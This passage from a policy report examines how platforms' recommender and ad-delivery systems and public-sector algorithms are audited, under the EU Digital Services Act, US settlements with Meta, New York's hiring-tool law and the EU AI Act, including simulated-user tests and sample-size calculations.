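- X had not kept the documents supporting its risk assessment as the law requires.

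FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce risks. It also did some of its own testing and found, for instance, that X's tool for reporting illegal content worked worldwide, although X had stated that it worked only in the EU. But FTI's criticisms of the recommender systems mostly concern missing assessments and controls, and its summary includes no measurement of what the feed showed people. Albert warns that even an audit this critical can reduce a social problem to a checklist.

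X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued that the law was still unclear, that the Commission's investigation was continuing, and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, for the second round. BDO withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. According to KPMG, BDO gave only positive opinions on individual obligations, some with comments, but its overall verdict was negative because of the number of open investigations.

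Therefore, no later opinions had followed up on FTI's negative ones, and nobody had established that X had fixed the problems. The timing does not prove why X changed firms. Some other EU audit rules require companies to rotate auditors to protect independence. But of the 19 companies that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had switched.

FTI concluded that X complied with its duty to keep a public archive of advertisements containing the required information, though it thought the archive might be impractical to use. In a final decision in December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, partly because the archive lacked essential data and was hard to access. The archive may have changed between FTI's check and the period the Commission examined. If it had not, FTI could have found the gaps by placing test advertisements and checking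 whether complete records appeared.

### What the Commission found in the feeds

In 2026 the Commission published several findings, all preliminary, on the design of TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. The companies can examine the evidence and reply, and the Commission may still change its conclusions.

The first came on 6 February and concerned TikTok's "addictive design", including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. TikTok could have compiled both figures from its ordinary records before writing the assessment. The Commission also considered the app's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss.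 A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that the company would challenge them by every means available.

MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that in July the European Commission raised similar objections to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram. That month the Commission also issued separate findings on the default settings of minors' TikTok accounts. It wants TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos to other users through its main feed.

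The finding most directly about a recommender system came on 6 November. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which a user who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image receives more and more of the same. Investigators chose to study videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. The concern is the effect of seeing hundreds of these videos, even if any one of them might be harmless.

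A test of individual videos could easily miss such a problem. Suppose 1,000 people each watch 100 videos. Of these people, 990 see one video about extreme dieting and the other ten see 80. Dieting videos then make up only 1.8% of everything the platform showed, so a random sample of videos would look reassuring. To find the ten people, a tester has to follow each user's sequence of recommendations.

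*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, in which the company acknowledges that repeated exposure to permitted videos, or "Concentrated Content", may harm well-being. TikTok combined this risk with several others, such as dangerous online challenges, and rated the group Medium-High before its safeguards and Medium after them.

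The main safeguard is "dispersion", which means avoiding a run of similar videos on certain themes. Isola points out that the assessment does not specify how much repetition TikTok allows. To support the lower rating, the company cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok has no reason to remove, so the number of removals cannot show whether dispersion works. TikTok also reported how many people had adopted the tools that users control, but not whether their feeds improved.

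Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the Commission's investigators looked at the results, analysing about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. An official said the testing had not required access to the exact algorithm. TikTok did not immediately respond to Martin's request for comment.

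Outsiders cannot yet judge how strong this evidence is. The Commission keeps its specific testing methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them, and the published findings omit how often TikTok's feed produced a rabbit hole. Officials took two and a half years to develop their methods, far longer than an annual audit allows.

TikTok, however, could have tested dispersion much sooner by taking users who had just watched several sad videos and counting how many of their next few hundred recommendations were on the same theme, with and without the safeguard. It may already have had a suitable comparison group. Martin, citing Bloomberg, describes an internal review which found that TikTok had excluded about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing these users with others could have shown how much the changes reduced exposure. The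 excluded users included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide, though the review does not establish that the feed caused his death.

KPMG was also well placed to ask for such a test, because the Act entitles auditors to all relevant data. But the Commission had opened its investigation of TikTok in 2024, and KPMG gave no opinion that year on whether the company had properly assessed and reduced its risks.

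### The latest filings

Companies began publishing their 2026 risk assessments and audits in late November, and some are still unpublished. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child-protection procedures with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Auditors therefore have a more specific standard than they did in the first round, at least on child protection.

Some of the new figures still describe activity rather than results. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear what share of AI-generated videos this represented. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed images made elsewhere. The Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, generated sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

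Earlier filings had also changed little from year to year. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive development between two sets of assessments of the risks to elections and public debate. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) concluded that the filings, in their current form, were unlikely to provide meaningful accountability.

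On 3 December, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. These had been seen billions of times in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The risk had appeared, largely unchanged, in Meta's first four annual assessments. The Commission thinks Meta failed to learn from this experience, for example by not adapting its detection of fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk. Meta can respond in writing before any final decision.

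### The auditors' defence

Auditors have reason to be cautious, because the law requires "effective" safeguards but doesn't specify, for example, how many sad videos a feed may show in a row. Forvis Mazars, an audit firm, argued that the Commission or an independent body should set the criteria, including sample sizes and the threshold for a serious problem. Otherwise, two auditors could examine identical feeds and reach opposite conclusions. CCIA Europe (2023), a trade group representing technology companies, went further and proposed limiting the first years of audits to obligations that can be checked with a yes or no. That would have made the reports more consistent but left out most of the questions about recommender systems.

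Auditors also worry about legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Such a conflict arose over FTI's favourable opinion of X's advertising archive. But a contradiction also gives the public a reason to ask what the auditor missed. Holznagel thinks some disagreement between auditors and regulators is healthy while everyone is working out what the law requires.

The system is still new, and there are signs of improvement. KPMG found that negative opinions on the two articles specifically about recommender systems fell from between 13% and 25%, depending on the obligation, to zero in the second round. Those articles only require platforms to explain how their feeds work and give users some control, so the improvement does not show that the feeds became safer. More encouragingly, auditors checked these obligations at least partly by direct testing, because no platform's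 internal controls were good enough to rely on alone. One auditor gave a platform a negative opinion on manipulative design partly because of its infinite scroll.

Without agreed benchmarks, an auditor has good reason to hesitate before declaring a feed lawful or unlawful, but should still measure it. KPMG could have reported how many of a user's next 100 videos repeated the same theme and left the Commission to decide whether that was too many. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors gather this kind of evidence through simulated-user audits, in which automated accounts with set characteristics use a platform and record what it shows them.

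## Testing feeds and advertising from outside

A simulated-user audit needs no help from the platform, because anyone can open an account and record what appears. Researchers have tested TikTok's feed this way. They have used a related method on Facebook, buying advertisements and seeing who receives them.

### How a simulated-user audit works

Solarova and colleagues illustrate the method with the European ban on using profiling to target advertising at minors, which the first official audits barely tested. Their proposed test has six steps:

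1. Ask a question that a measurement can answer. Here it is whether a platform shows minors fewer personalised advertisements than adults.
2. Create the users. One set of accounts has ages from 14 to 17 and the other from 18 to 25. Both sets have the same mix of interests (such as beauty, gaming and fitness), genders and EU countries.
3. Script their behaviour. Each account first searches for and watches videos on its topic, then uses the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days.
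4. Record everything the platform shows each account.
5. Label the recordings. A person or an AI model decides which items are advertisements and whether each one matches the account's interest.
6. Compare the groups, using a statistical test to check whether the difference is larger than chance would normally produce.

Only age differs between the two sets, so a clear difference in advertising must come from how the platform treats age. The proposed rule for interpreting the results is weaker. Under this rule, a platform counts as profiling minors unless they see significantly fewer personalised advertisements than adults do. Suppose a platform profiles nobody, and 20% of all its advertisements are about beauty. Beauty fans of every age would see about 20% beauty advertisements, so the platform would wrongly count as profiling minors. If the platform did profile users, and showed 40% beauty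 advertisements to young beauty fans and 60% to adult ones, it would wrongly pass because the minors' figure is lower. A better test compares minors who like beauty with minors who don't.

### A test of advertising to minors on TikTok

Several of the same researchers ran a smaller test with this better comparison in Germany in December 2025. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) paired an account for a user aged 16 or 17 with one for a user aged 20 or 21 of the same sex and with the same interest. After a day of training, each account ran on TikTok for an hour a day for ten days, watching, liking and bookmarking videos on its topic and skipping the rest. The team dropped a fourth pair, focused on politics, because its videos were too hard to label reliably. The other six accounts received 7,095 videos, and an AI model classified 1,346 of them as advertising.

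Under the Digital Services Act, a video counts as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. The team therefore separated these formal advertisements from other commercial videos, such as those in which a brand pays a creator to recommend a product. Creators had left most of the other commercial videos unlabelled.

| Minor's interest | Formal advertisements matching it | Other commercial videos matching it | Other commercial videos on that topic shown to the other two minors |
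|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 | 5 of 89 |
| Fitness | None shown | 40 of 45 | 10 of 192 |
| Gaming | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 | 0 of 193 |

TikTok clearly limits formal advertising to minors. Formal ads made up about 1% of the videos shown to minors and 11% of those shown to adults. The paper also concludes that TikTok complies with the ban on profiling, but this rests on only 28 ads. Three of the seven ads shown to the gaming fan were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 shown to the other minors. The paper reports this gap as statistically significant, but it uses a test that is unreliable for such small numbers. An exact calculation suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twelve, so the data neither establish nor rule out profiling.

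The pattern in the other commercial videos is much too strong to be chance, but it isn't evidence of a hidden system for targeting minors. TikTok personalises the whole feed, so an account that watches beauty videos will get more of them, including those that sell something, and the adult accounts showed a similar pattern. The results do show that the legal ban doesn't cover most of the advertising these accounts saw. The 16-year-old beauty fan's account received 140 unlabelled promotions in ten days, and an auditor could miss all of them and still correctly report that TikTok obeyed the ban.

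### False explanations

Scripted accounts are also useful for checking what a platform tells its users, because the tester knows exactly what each account has done, whereas a real user might have forgotten an old comment. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, compared their accounts' behaviour with the reasons TikTok gave for recommending videos. The earlier 34% figure, for recommendations that TikTok attributed to comments an account had never posted, comes from their study.

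The explanations also always included generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country. The test shows that an auditor shouldn't treat these explanations as evidence of how the feed works, though it can't show why TikTok chose the videos. The test may be hard to repeat, because explanatory features that researchers had studied later disappeared from TikTok, according to Solarova and colleagues.

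### Harmful recommendations in three countries

In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) tested whether TikTok protects younger users from harmful videos. They ran three accounts for each combination of country (France, Italy or Sweden) and stated age (13, 16, 19 or 40). Around New Year they used the accounts only to scroll. In April they scrolled, searched for harmful keywords and scrolled again. They collected 36,971 different videos. An AI model labelled a sample of about 5,200 for roughly $50, using eight frames and the text from each video.

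During ordinary scrolling, the model classified between 24% and 28% of the videos shown to 13-year-olds as harmful, depending on the country. In France the rate was about the same at every age, so the youngest accounts had no visible extra protection. The highest rate was 48.6%, for 19-year-olds in Italy. When accounts searched for harmful keywords, 35% to 56% of the results were harmful, but the share of harmful videos in their feeds returned to its earlier level afterwards.

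These percentages depend on how harm was defined and measured. "Harmful" covered 13 categories based on TikTok's own guidelines, including gambling and alcohol, and the largest category was sexually suggestive content. The model's agreement with native speakers was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the model and the people each flagged a third of the videos, that score would mean they agreed on about 74% of them. Giving the model whole videos instead of eight frames raised the estimated rates by 3 to 12 percentage points. Comparisons between accounts are more reliable than the absolute figures, but the model's errors affect them too. When the researchers corrected for the known errors, France overtook Italy at age 40.

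The accounts also scrolled on within a second, which gave TikTok very little sign of what interested them. The test therefore can't confirm or refute the European Commission's preliminary finding of a "rabbit hole effect", which concerns people who watch sad videos. Testing that finding would require accounts that linger on sad videos and skip others. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, a 2025 audit, trained hundreds of accounts on partisan videos in a similar way. The accounts viewed about 394,000 videos across 323 experiments.

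### Who sees a job advertisement

An advertiser on Facebook first chooses who may see an advertisement, and Facebook then decides which of those people see it. By 2019 Facebook had settled several discrimination lawsuits by removing age, gender and postcode from the targeting options for housing, job and credit advertisements. An auditor could have confirmed the change by opening the advertising tool.

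The second stage could still produce unequal results. Whenever Facebook has space for an advertisement, it holds an automatic auction. The winner depends partly on how much the advertiser bids and partly on how Facebook predicts the user will respond. If the software predicts that men are more likely to click on an advertisement for lumber jobs, it may show the advertisement mainly to men, even if the employer wanted to reach everyone.

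Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, isolated this stage with paired advertisements:

1. They wrote advertisements for different jobs, such as lumberjack and supermarket cashier.
2. They gave each one the same target audience and budget and ran them all at the same time. The advertisements therefore faced the same competition from other advertisers.
3. They read the sex of the people reached from Facebook's own reports. Facebook didn't report race, so they used North Carolina voter records to build an audience of white people from some areas and Black people from others. The location of each viewer then indicated their race.
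4. They compared the audiences. For housing, they repeated the test with the areas swapped, in case local tastes explained the difference.

In the most extreme cases, the audience for job advertisements was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashiers, and 75% Black for taxi drivers. The Black share of the audience for housing advertisements ranged from 51% to 72%.

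Facebook might have shown some advertisements to more men and others to more women because of users' clicks while the advertisements were running. To test this, the researchers used pictures that were 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square. Among US users in general, Facebook still showed the stereotypically masculine pictures to an audience that was 58% male and the feminine ones to an audience that was 44% male. Viewers couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had almost certainly classified the images itself.

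The experiments covered only the researchers' own advertisements, so they can't show how far job or housing advertisements in general were skewed. They are also not a legal finding. But they countered Facebook's claim, made in response to a government lawsuit, that there was "no evidence" that its delivery system contributed to discrimination.

### The settlement with Meta

In June 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a US Justice Department lawsuit over housing advertisements. Meta denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022) but paid a $115,054 penalty, the legal maximum. According to the Justice Department, Meta also agreed to stop using one of its audience tools for housing advertisements and to build the Variance Reduction System, which makes the delivery of those advertisements more even. Meta introduced the system in 2023 and later extended it voluntarily to job and credit advertisements.

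Meta's system compares the people who see an advertisement with those who could have seen it. Suppose men and women in the target audience normally receive equal numbers of advertisements, but one for an apartment goes 40% to men and 60% to women. The "variance" is half the sum of the two gaps, (10 + 10) ÷ 2, or 10 percentage points. The system then adjusts the advertiser's bids for different users to bring the two groups closer to their usual shares. Meta must keep the variance by sex within 10 points for 91.7% of housing advertisements shown at least 1,000 times, and the variance by estimated race within 10 points for 81% of them.

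The consultancy Guidehouse checks Meta's compliance. Meta pays Guidehouse, though the Justice Department had to consent to its appointment. Guidehouse recalculates the results from totals that Meta supplies, so it can catch arithmetic mistakes. It runs no advertisements of its own and has little means of finding mistakes in the totals.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran that missing behavioural check in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They placed each advertisement twice and declared one copy as a housing advertisement to switch the system on. They promoted other things, such as golf, hair products and colleges, to avoid breaking the rules for real housing advertisements.

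| Across 36 pairs | System off | System on |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by race within 10 points | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Average number of people reached | – | 9.8% lower |
| Average cost of reaching the same number of people | – | 12.0% higher |

Variance by sex was already below 5 points in 15 of the other 18 pairs, so the system had less to correct there. The figures for race somewhat overstate how well the system works. Outsiders don't know the shares that Meta is aiming for, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the results of the advertisements with the system on, which were then bound to look close to the target. Delivery still changed a lot. The audience for an advertisement for a hair product was 60% to 65% Black with the system off and about 43% Black with it on.

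The voluntary extension seemed much weaker. When the researchers declared the same hair advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, the audience was 55% to 60% Black. They tested only one advertisement, on three audiences, and Meta had no legal duty to meet the housing targets in those categories. But an employer who read that the system now covered job advertisements might reasonably have expected the same effect.

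Imana and colleagues also criticise the targets themselves:

- The settlement counts how often an advertisement appears, not how many people see it. Showing it once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would earn a perfect score.
- A tiny advertisement counts as much as a huge one. In a sample of US political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. If housing advertisements follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. The researchers don't claim that it does.
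- Meta can even out delivery by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group, without reaching anyone new in the other. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups saw less of it.

The researchers tried dividing an advertiser's budget between groups instead. In their tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at lower cost. Meta's design therefore caused the loss of reach, which fairness did not require.

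The settlement placed Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. It did not cover education advertisements. Imana and colleagues cite *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) as evidence that the delivery of those ads is biased too.

### How long a result lasts

An outside test can go out of date quickly. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat earlier studies of what shapes the feed. The work took about nine person-months, partly because TikTok's website had changed and the old software no longer worked. One of the original studies found that following a creator had the strongest effect, but more than three years later, watch time mattered most.

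TikTok's algorithm may have changed, but the test accounts may also have produced misleading results. The researchers used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts, and found that the recommender might have ignored some of their likes and follows. Following a creator on the website didn't seem to work even for ordinary users. This audit and both 2026 audits used the website, but most people use TikTok on a phone, so the results may not apply to the app.

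The new results were stable when the team repeated some tests soon afterwards, which suggests that a careful audit can be reliable for a short time. But choosing a different measure could completely change the findings. In the German test, minors look well protected by the total number of commercial videos (265, against 1,081 for adults) but heavily targeted by the share that matched their interests. A regulator that wants to compare one year with the next therefore has to fix the measure in advance and keep running the same test.

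Simulated users are also much simpler than people. The German accounts were new and each had a single interest, while a real teenager has several interests and years of history. Such accounts can show that a platform responds to age or watch time, but not how many real people it harms. Researchers need outcome data to measure that, either from the platform or from users who request their own histories and donate them.

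### Researchers' access to data in 2026

Platforms can block test accounts, and their terms of service often forbid automated ones. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act permits researchers to break those terms when they study systemic risks. The provision requires very large platforms to give eligible researchers access to publicly accessible data. It doesn't mention fake accounts, so a platform could dispute that interpretation.

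Researchers gained a second route on 29 October 2025, when detailed rules for access to unpublished data took effect. They apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, data security and the purpose of the project before it asks the platform for the data. A researcher could request the results of a platform's internal experiments on its feed, which can't be obtained with simulated accounts.

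The legal right has been hard to use. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain even public data. That December it issued a final decision against X, finding that X's terms unlawfully barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. The decision also covered X's advertising archive.

Published data can also be too coarse to explain a result. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) relied on Meta's public advertising library, which gives only rough information about who saw an advertisement and none about how the auction set its price. The study could describe differences in delivery between men and women but couldn't establish what caused them. The European access rules cover only research on risks within the EU, so they don't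 help someone investigating housing advertisements in the United States.

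## Which checks would have caught these failures, and who could have run them

In most of these cases, the organisation running the system could have obtained the data needed to detect the failure before launch or soon afterwards. The brackets give the section that describes each case.

| Case | Check that would have shown the failure | Earliest date its data existed | Who held the data | What exposed the failure |
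|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstart (Lending) | Identical applications from different colleges; approval rates by group | About 2017, when Upstart began reporting to the federal bureau | Upstart; anyone could request quotes | An advocacy group's test in 2020 and a monitor's report in 2022, neither of them a legal finding |
| Earnest (Lending) | Approval rates by estimated race, with and without the school's default rate | Before the product's launch | Earnest | Massachusetts's allegations, settled in 2025 without a trial |
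| Apple Card disputes (Lending) | Sample disputes sent through Apple's system | Before the launch in August 2019 | Apple and Goldman Sachs | The federal bureau's orders in 2024 |
| Robodebt (Welfare automation) | 100 random debts recalculated from payslips | The 2015 pilots | Employers and recipients; the department could demand employers' records | Press reports, tribunal rulings and two court cases, the last in 2019 |
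| MiDAS (Welfare automation) | Ten random fraud findings compared with their files | October 2013 | Michigan's unemployment agency | The state's own reviews in 2016 and 2017 |
| Rotterdam (Welfare automation) | Flagging rates by group | Before launch, from old investigations | The city and Accenture | Journalists who obtained the model and its training data |
| UK benefit advances (Welfare automation) | Referral rates and results by group | The model's first months of use | The Department for Work and Pensions | The department's own analysis, published after outside pressure |
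| Smart Check (Amsterdam) | A pilot with results by group | Summer 2023 | The city | The city's own pilot |
| TikTok's feed (Recommender systems) | Repeated themes in users' feeds, with and without TikTok's safeguard | 2022 or earlier | TikTok | The European Commission's tests, which led to a preliminary finding in 2026 |
| Facebook job advertisements (Testing feeds) | Paired advertisements with the same audience and budget | As soon as the advertisements ran | Facebook; any advertiser could run the test | Researchers' experiments in 2019 |

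Outsiders exposed seven of these ten failures, although the operator was better placed to find each one. Amsterdam was the only operator that looked for the problem from the start, found it within months and stopped using the model.

### Cheap checks and live tests

Recalculating debts, reading fraud files, sending test disputes and requesting loan quotes all take little work, because they need few cases and almost no statistics. The welfare checks would have worked because errors were so common, and the loan quotes would have worked because the tester changed only the college from one request to the next.

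Comparing groups takes more work, because the tester needs hundreds or thousands of cases and a record or estimate of each person's group. Earnest, Rotterdam and the British department could still have done this with old files or early decisions, without exposing anyone to a new risk.

Some failures appear only in real use, because they depend on how people or other software respond. Facebook's delivery system chose audiences through live auctions, so a test on old records could not have fully reproduced its choices. Smart Check may have failed for a similar reason, if officers behaved differently once their decisions were real. A live test can still be small. The Facebook researchers needed only a set of their own advertisements, and Robodebt's pilots were large enough to reveal its error before the full launch.

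### How many cases a test needs

Amsterdam's first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. To detect a gap of that size reliably, a tester needs about 1,300 people in each group. The usual formula is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people per group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, meaning the test will show a gap one time in 20 when none exists. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it will detect a real gap of this size four times in five. With Amsterdam's figures, n is 7.85 × (0.146 + 0.118) ÷ 0.0016, or about 1,300.

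The formula divides by the square of the gap, so detecting a small gap requires a large sample. If the rates were 15.7% and 13.7%, the tester would need about 4,900 people per group.

Amsterdam's pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Even if half the applicants had been non-Dutch, it would have had only about a 60% chance of detecting the original gap. If a quarter had been non-Dutch, the chance would have been a little under 50%. Finding no significant difference in a pilot of this size is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair.

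A different calculation applies when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so testers use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 clean trials, the system could still fail 0.3% of the time, which is 3,000 failures in a million uses. To support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 uses, the tester would need 30,000 clean trials. One failure in 1,000 trials raises the upper bound to about 0.47%.

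Showing that a system is bad can take far fewer checks than showing that it is good. Reviewing ten files would almost certainly have exposed the problem with Michigan's fraud findings. To conclude that fewer than 1% of findings were wrong, a supervisor would need to review about 300 files and find no errors. A sensible agency would start with a small sample and review a larger one only if the first looked clean.

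The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. An auditor who checked a thousand debts owed by people with the same employer and a steady wage would learn little about how income averaging treats casual workers.

The rule also applies to tests of social media feeds. Suppose one user in 100 ends up with a feed full of sad videos. If an auditor runs 100 accounts that behave like randomly chosen users, there is a 37% chance that none will get such a feed. The auditor needs about 300 accounts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The auditor could find one sooner by scripting accounts to linger on sad videos.

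### What an auditor can see

An auditor's access limits which of these tests are possible.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit applications, open accounts or buy advertisements, then compare the results | How many real people the system harms, and usually whether its decisions about them were right |
| Outcome data | Compare error rates between groups and recheck random decisions | Why the system made a mistake, and often what happened to people it never selected |
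| Model internals, such as code, learned settings and training data | See which inputs raise a score, and run the model on new cases | How staff, applicants or users respond to the model |

Testing outputs requires the least cooperation, but the results can depend on small choices. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which test account settings and session length changed the conclusions about an algorithm.

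Access to a system's internals would not always have been the most useful kind, though it sounds like the strongest. Robodebt's program did what its designers intended, and the Ombudsman examined its business rules without recognising that averaging income was unlawful. Outcome data, such as a few recalculated debts, would have been much harder to misread. Internals are more useful for finding a cause. In Rotterdam, they let journalists see that being a woman raised a person's score.

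An auditor can sometimes test a system without holding the data. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documentation immediately after a records request, while the journalists had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. The city then ran the journalists' tests and returned totals for eight groupings. Lighthouse Reports suggests this approach could become a template for auditing public algorithms while protecting privacy. Auditors would rely less on the city's honesty if a regulator with legal access to the records reran a few of the tests.

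### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City has tried making a behavioural check compulsory. In July 2023 it began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool.

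The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group rate to get the group's "impact ratio", the same kind of measure as the adverse impact ratio in lending.

The New York audits measure real behaviour, but they do not cover age or disability. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, the first US federal settlement over biased hiring software concerned a system that automatically rejected older applicants. A New York audit would not have tested for that. The ratios also do not show whether the tool rejected qualified people.

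For tools that give scores instead of a yes or no, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 550 men and 450 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and they include 63 men and 37 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.59.

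The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it could face a claim under other discrimination laws.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used automated tools, and others may have sent notices by email or put an audit somewhere hard to find. An employer could also decide that its tool fell outside the law, which covers a tool only if its output replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. Employers using identical software could therefore have different duties, depending on how much weight they said they gave its output.

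Employers also had a financial reason not to publish their audits. The study calculated a maximum penalty of $547,500 a year for failing to comply, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the traditional warning level in US hiring. Most audited tools may have been reasonably fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. The study could not determine which explanation was right, and for the same reason nobody could use the published audits to establish whether discrimination had fallen.

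The New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, operators misrouted 75% of the calls.

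The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It has since gained more staff, more money and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and names algorithmic decisions as one of the department's priorities.

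New York's experience suggests that requiring a test achieves little when employers decide whether they need one and the regulator rarely checks their answer. A public register of every tool in use, including those employers consider exempt, would help with the first problem. Checking more often may take less work than it seems, since the Comptroller found most of the potential problems by rereading 32 published audits.

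The law also places the duty on employers, who mostly rent their tools from software vendors. *Null Compliance* notes that employers and their auditors typically lack access to the vendor's training data and internal systems. A small employer may hire too few people for a meaningful comparison, while the vendor could combine results from many customers.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on the companies that develop AI systems, which it calls providers. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring, software that sorts job applications and some systems that control access to public services as "high-risk" uses. Social media feeds mainly fall under the Digital Services Act instead. A scheme like Robodebt might fall outside the AI Act altogether, because the Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules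 written entirely by people.

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a provider to test a high-risk system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before selling it or putting it into use. This improves on New York's law because the provider has to decide in advance what counts as failure. But the provider chooses the threshold. The article sets no limit on how much more often a model may wrongly flag women than men, so a disagreement like the one between Upstart and its monitor could easily arise again.

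Other duties continue after launch. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, includes these:

- The provider must examine its data for bias and use data that reflect the setting in which customers will use the system.
- The system must be able to record its operation automatically, and the organisation using it must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
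- The organisation using the system must assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. If it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the authorities.
- Public bodies, and lenders that use AI for credit scoring, must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use.

These rules would have helped in several cases. For example, Amsterdam's training files contained a far larger share of suspicious applications than the city received, and a provider would now have to consider such a mismatch.

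Organisations can still meet parts of the law with paperwork instead of measurement. The rights assessment requires an organisation to describe how it will use the system, whom the system might harm and how staff will oversee it, but not to measure any of those things. The oversight rules require a design that helps people notice mistakes and avoid relying too much on the system, but they don't expressly require anyone to count the mistakes people catch. A bank already subject to EU internal governance rules meets its duty to monitor its AI system by following those rules, so it could meet that duty through a process audit alone.

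For most of these uses, the provider checks its own compliance and needs no outside approval, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a text that does not yet include this year's amendments. The provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documents, following steps reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and the Commission can extend that requirement to other uses. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes a system makes as it learns do not count as substantial if the provider planned for and documented them at the start.

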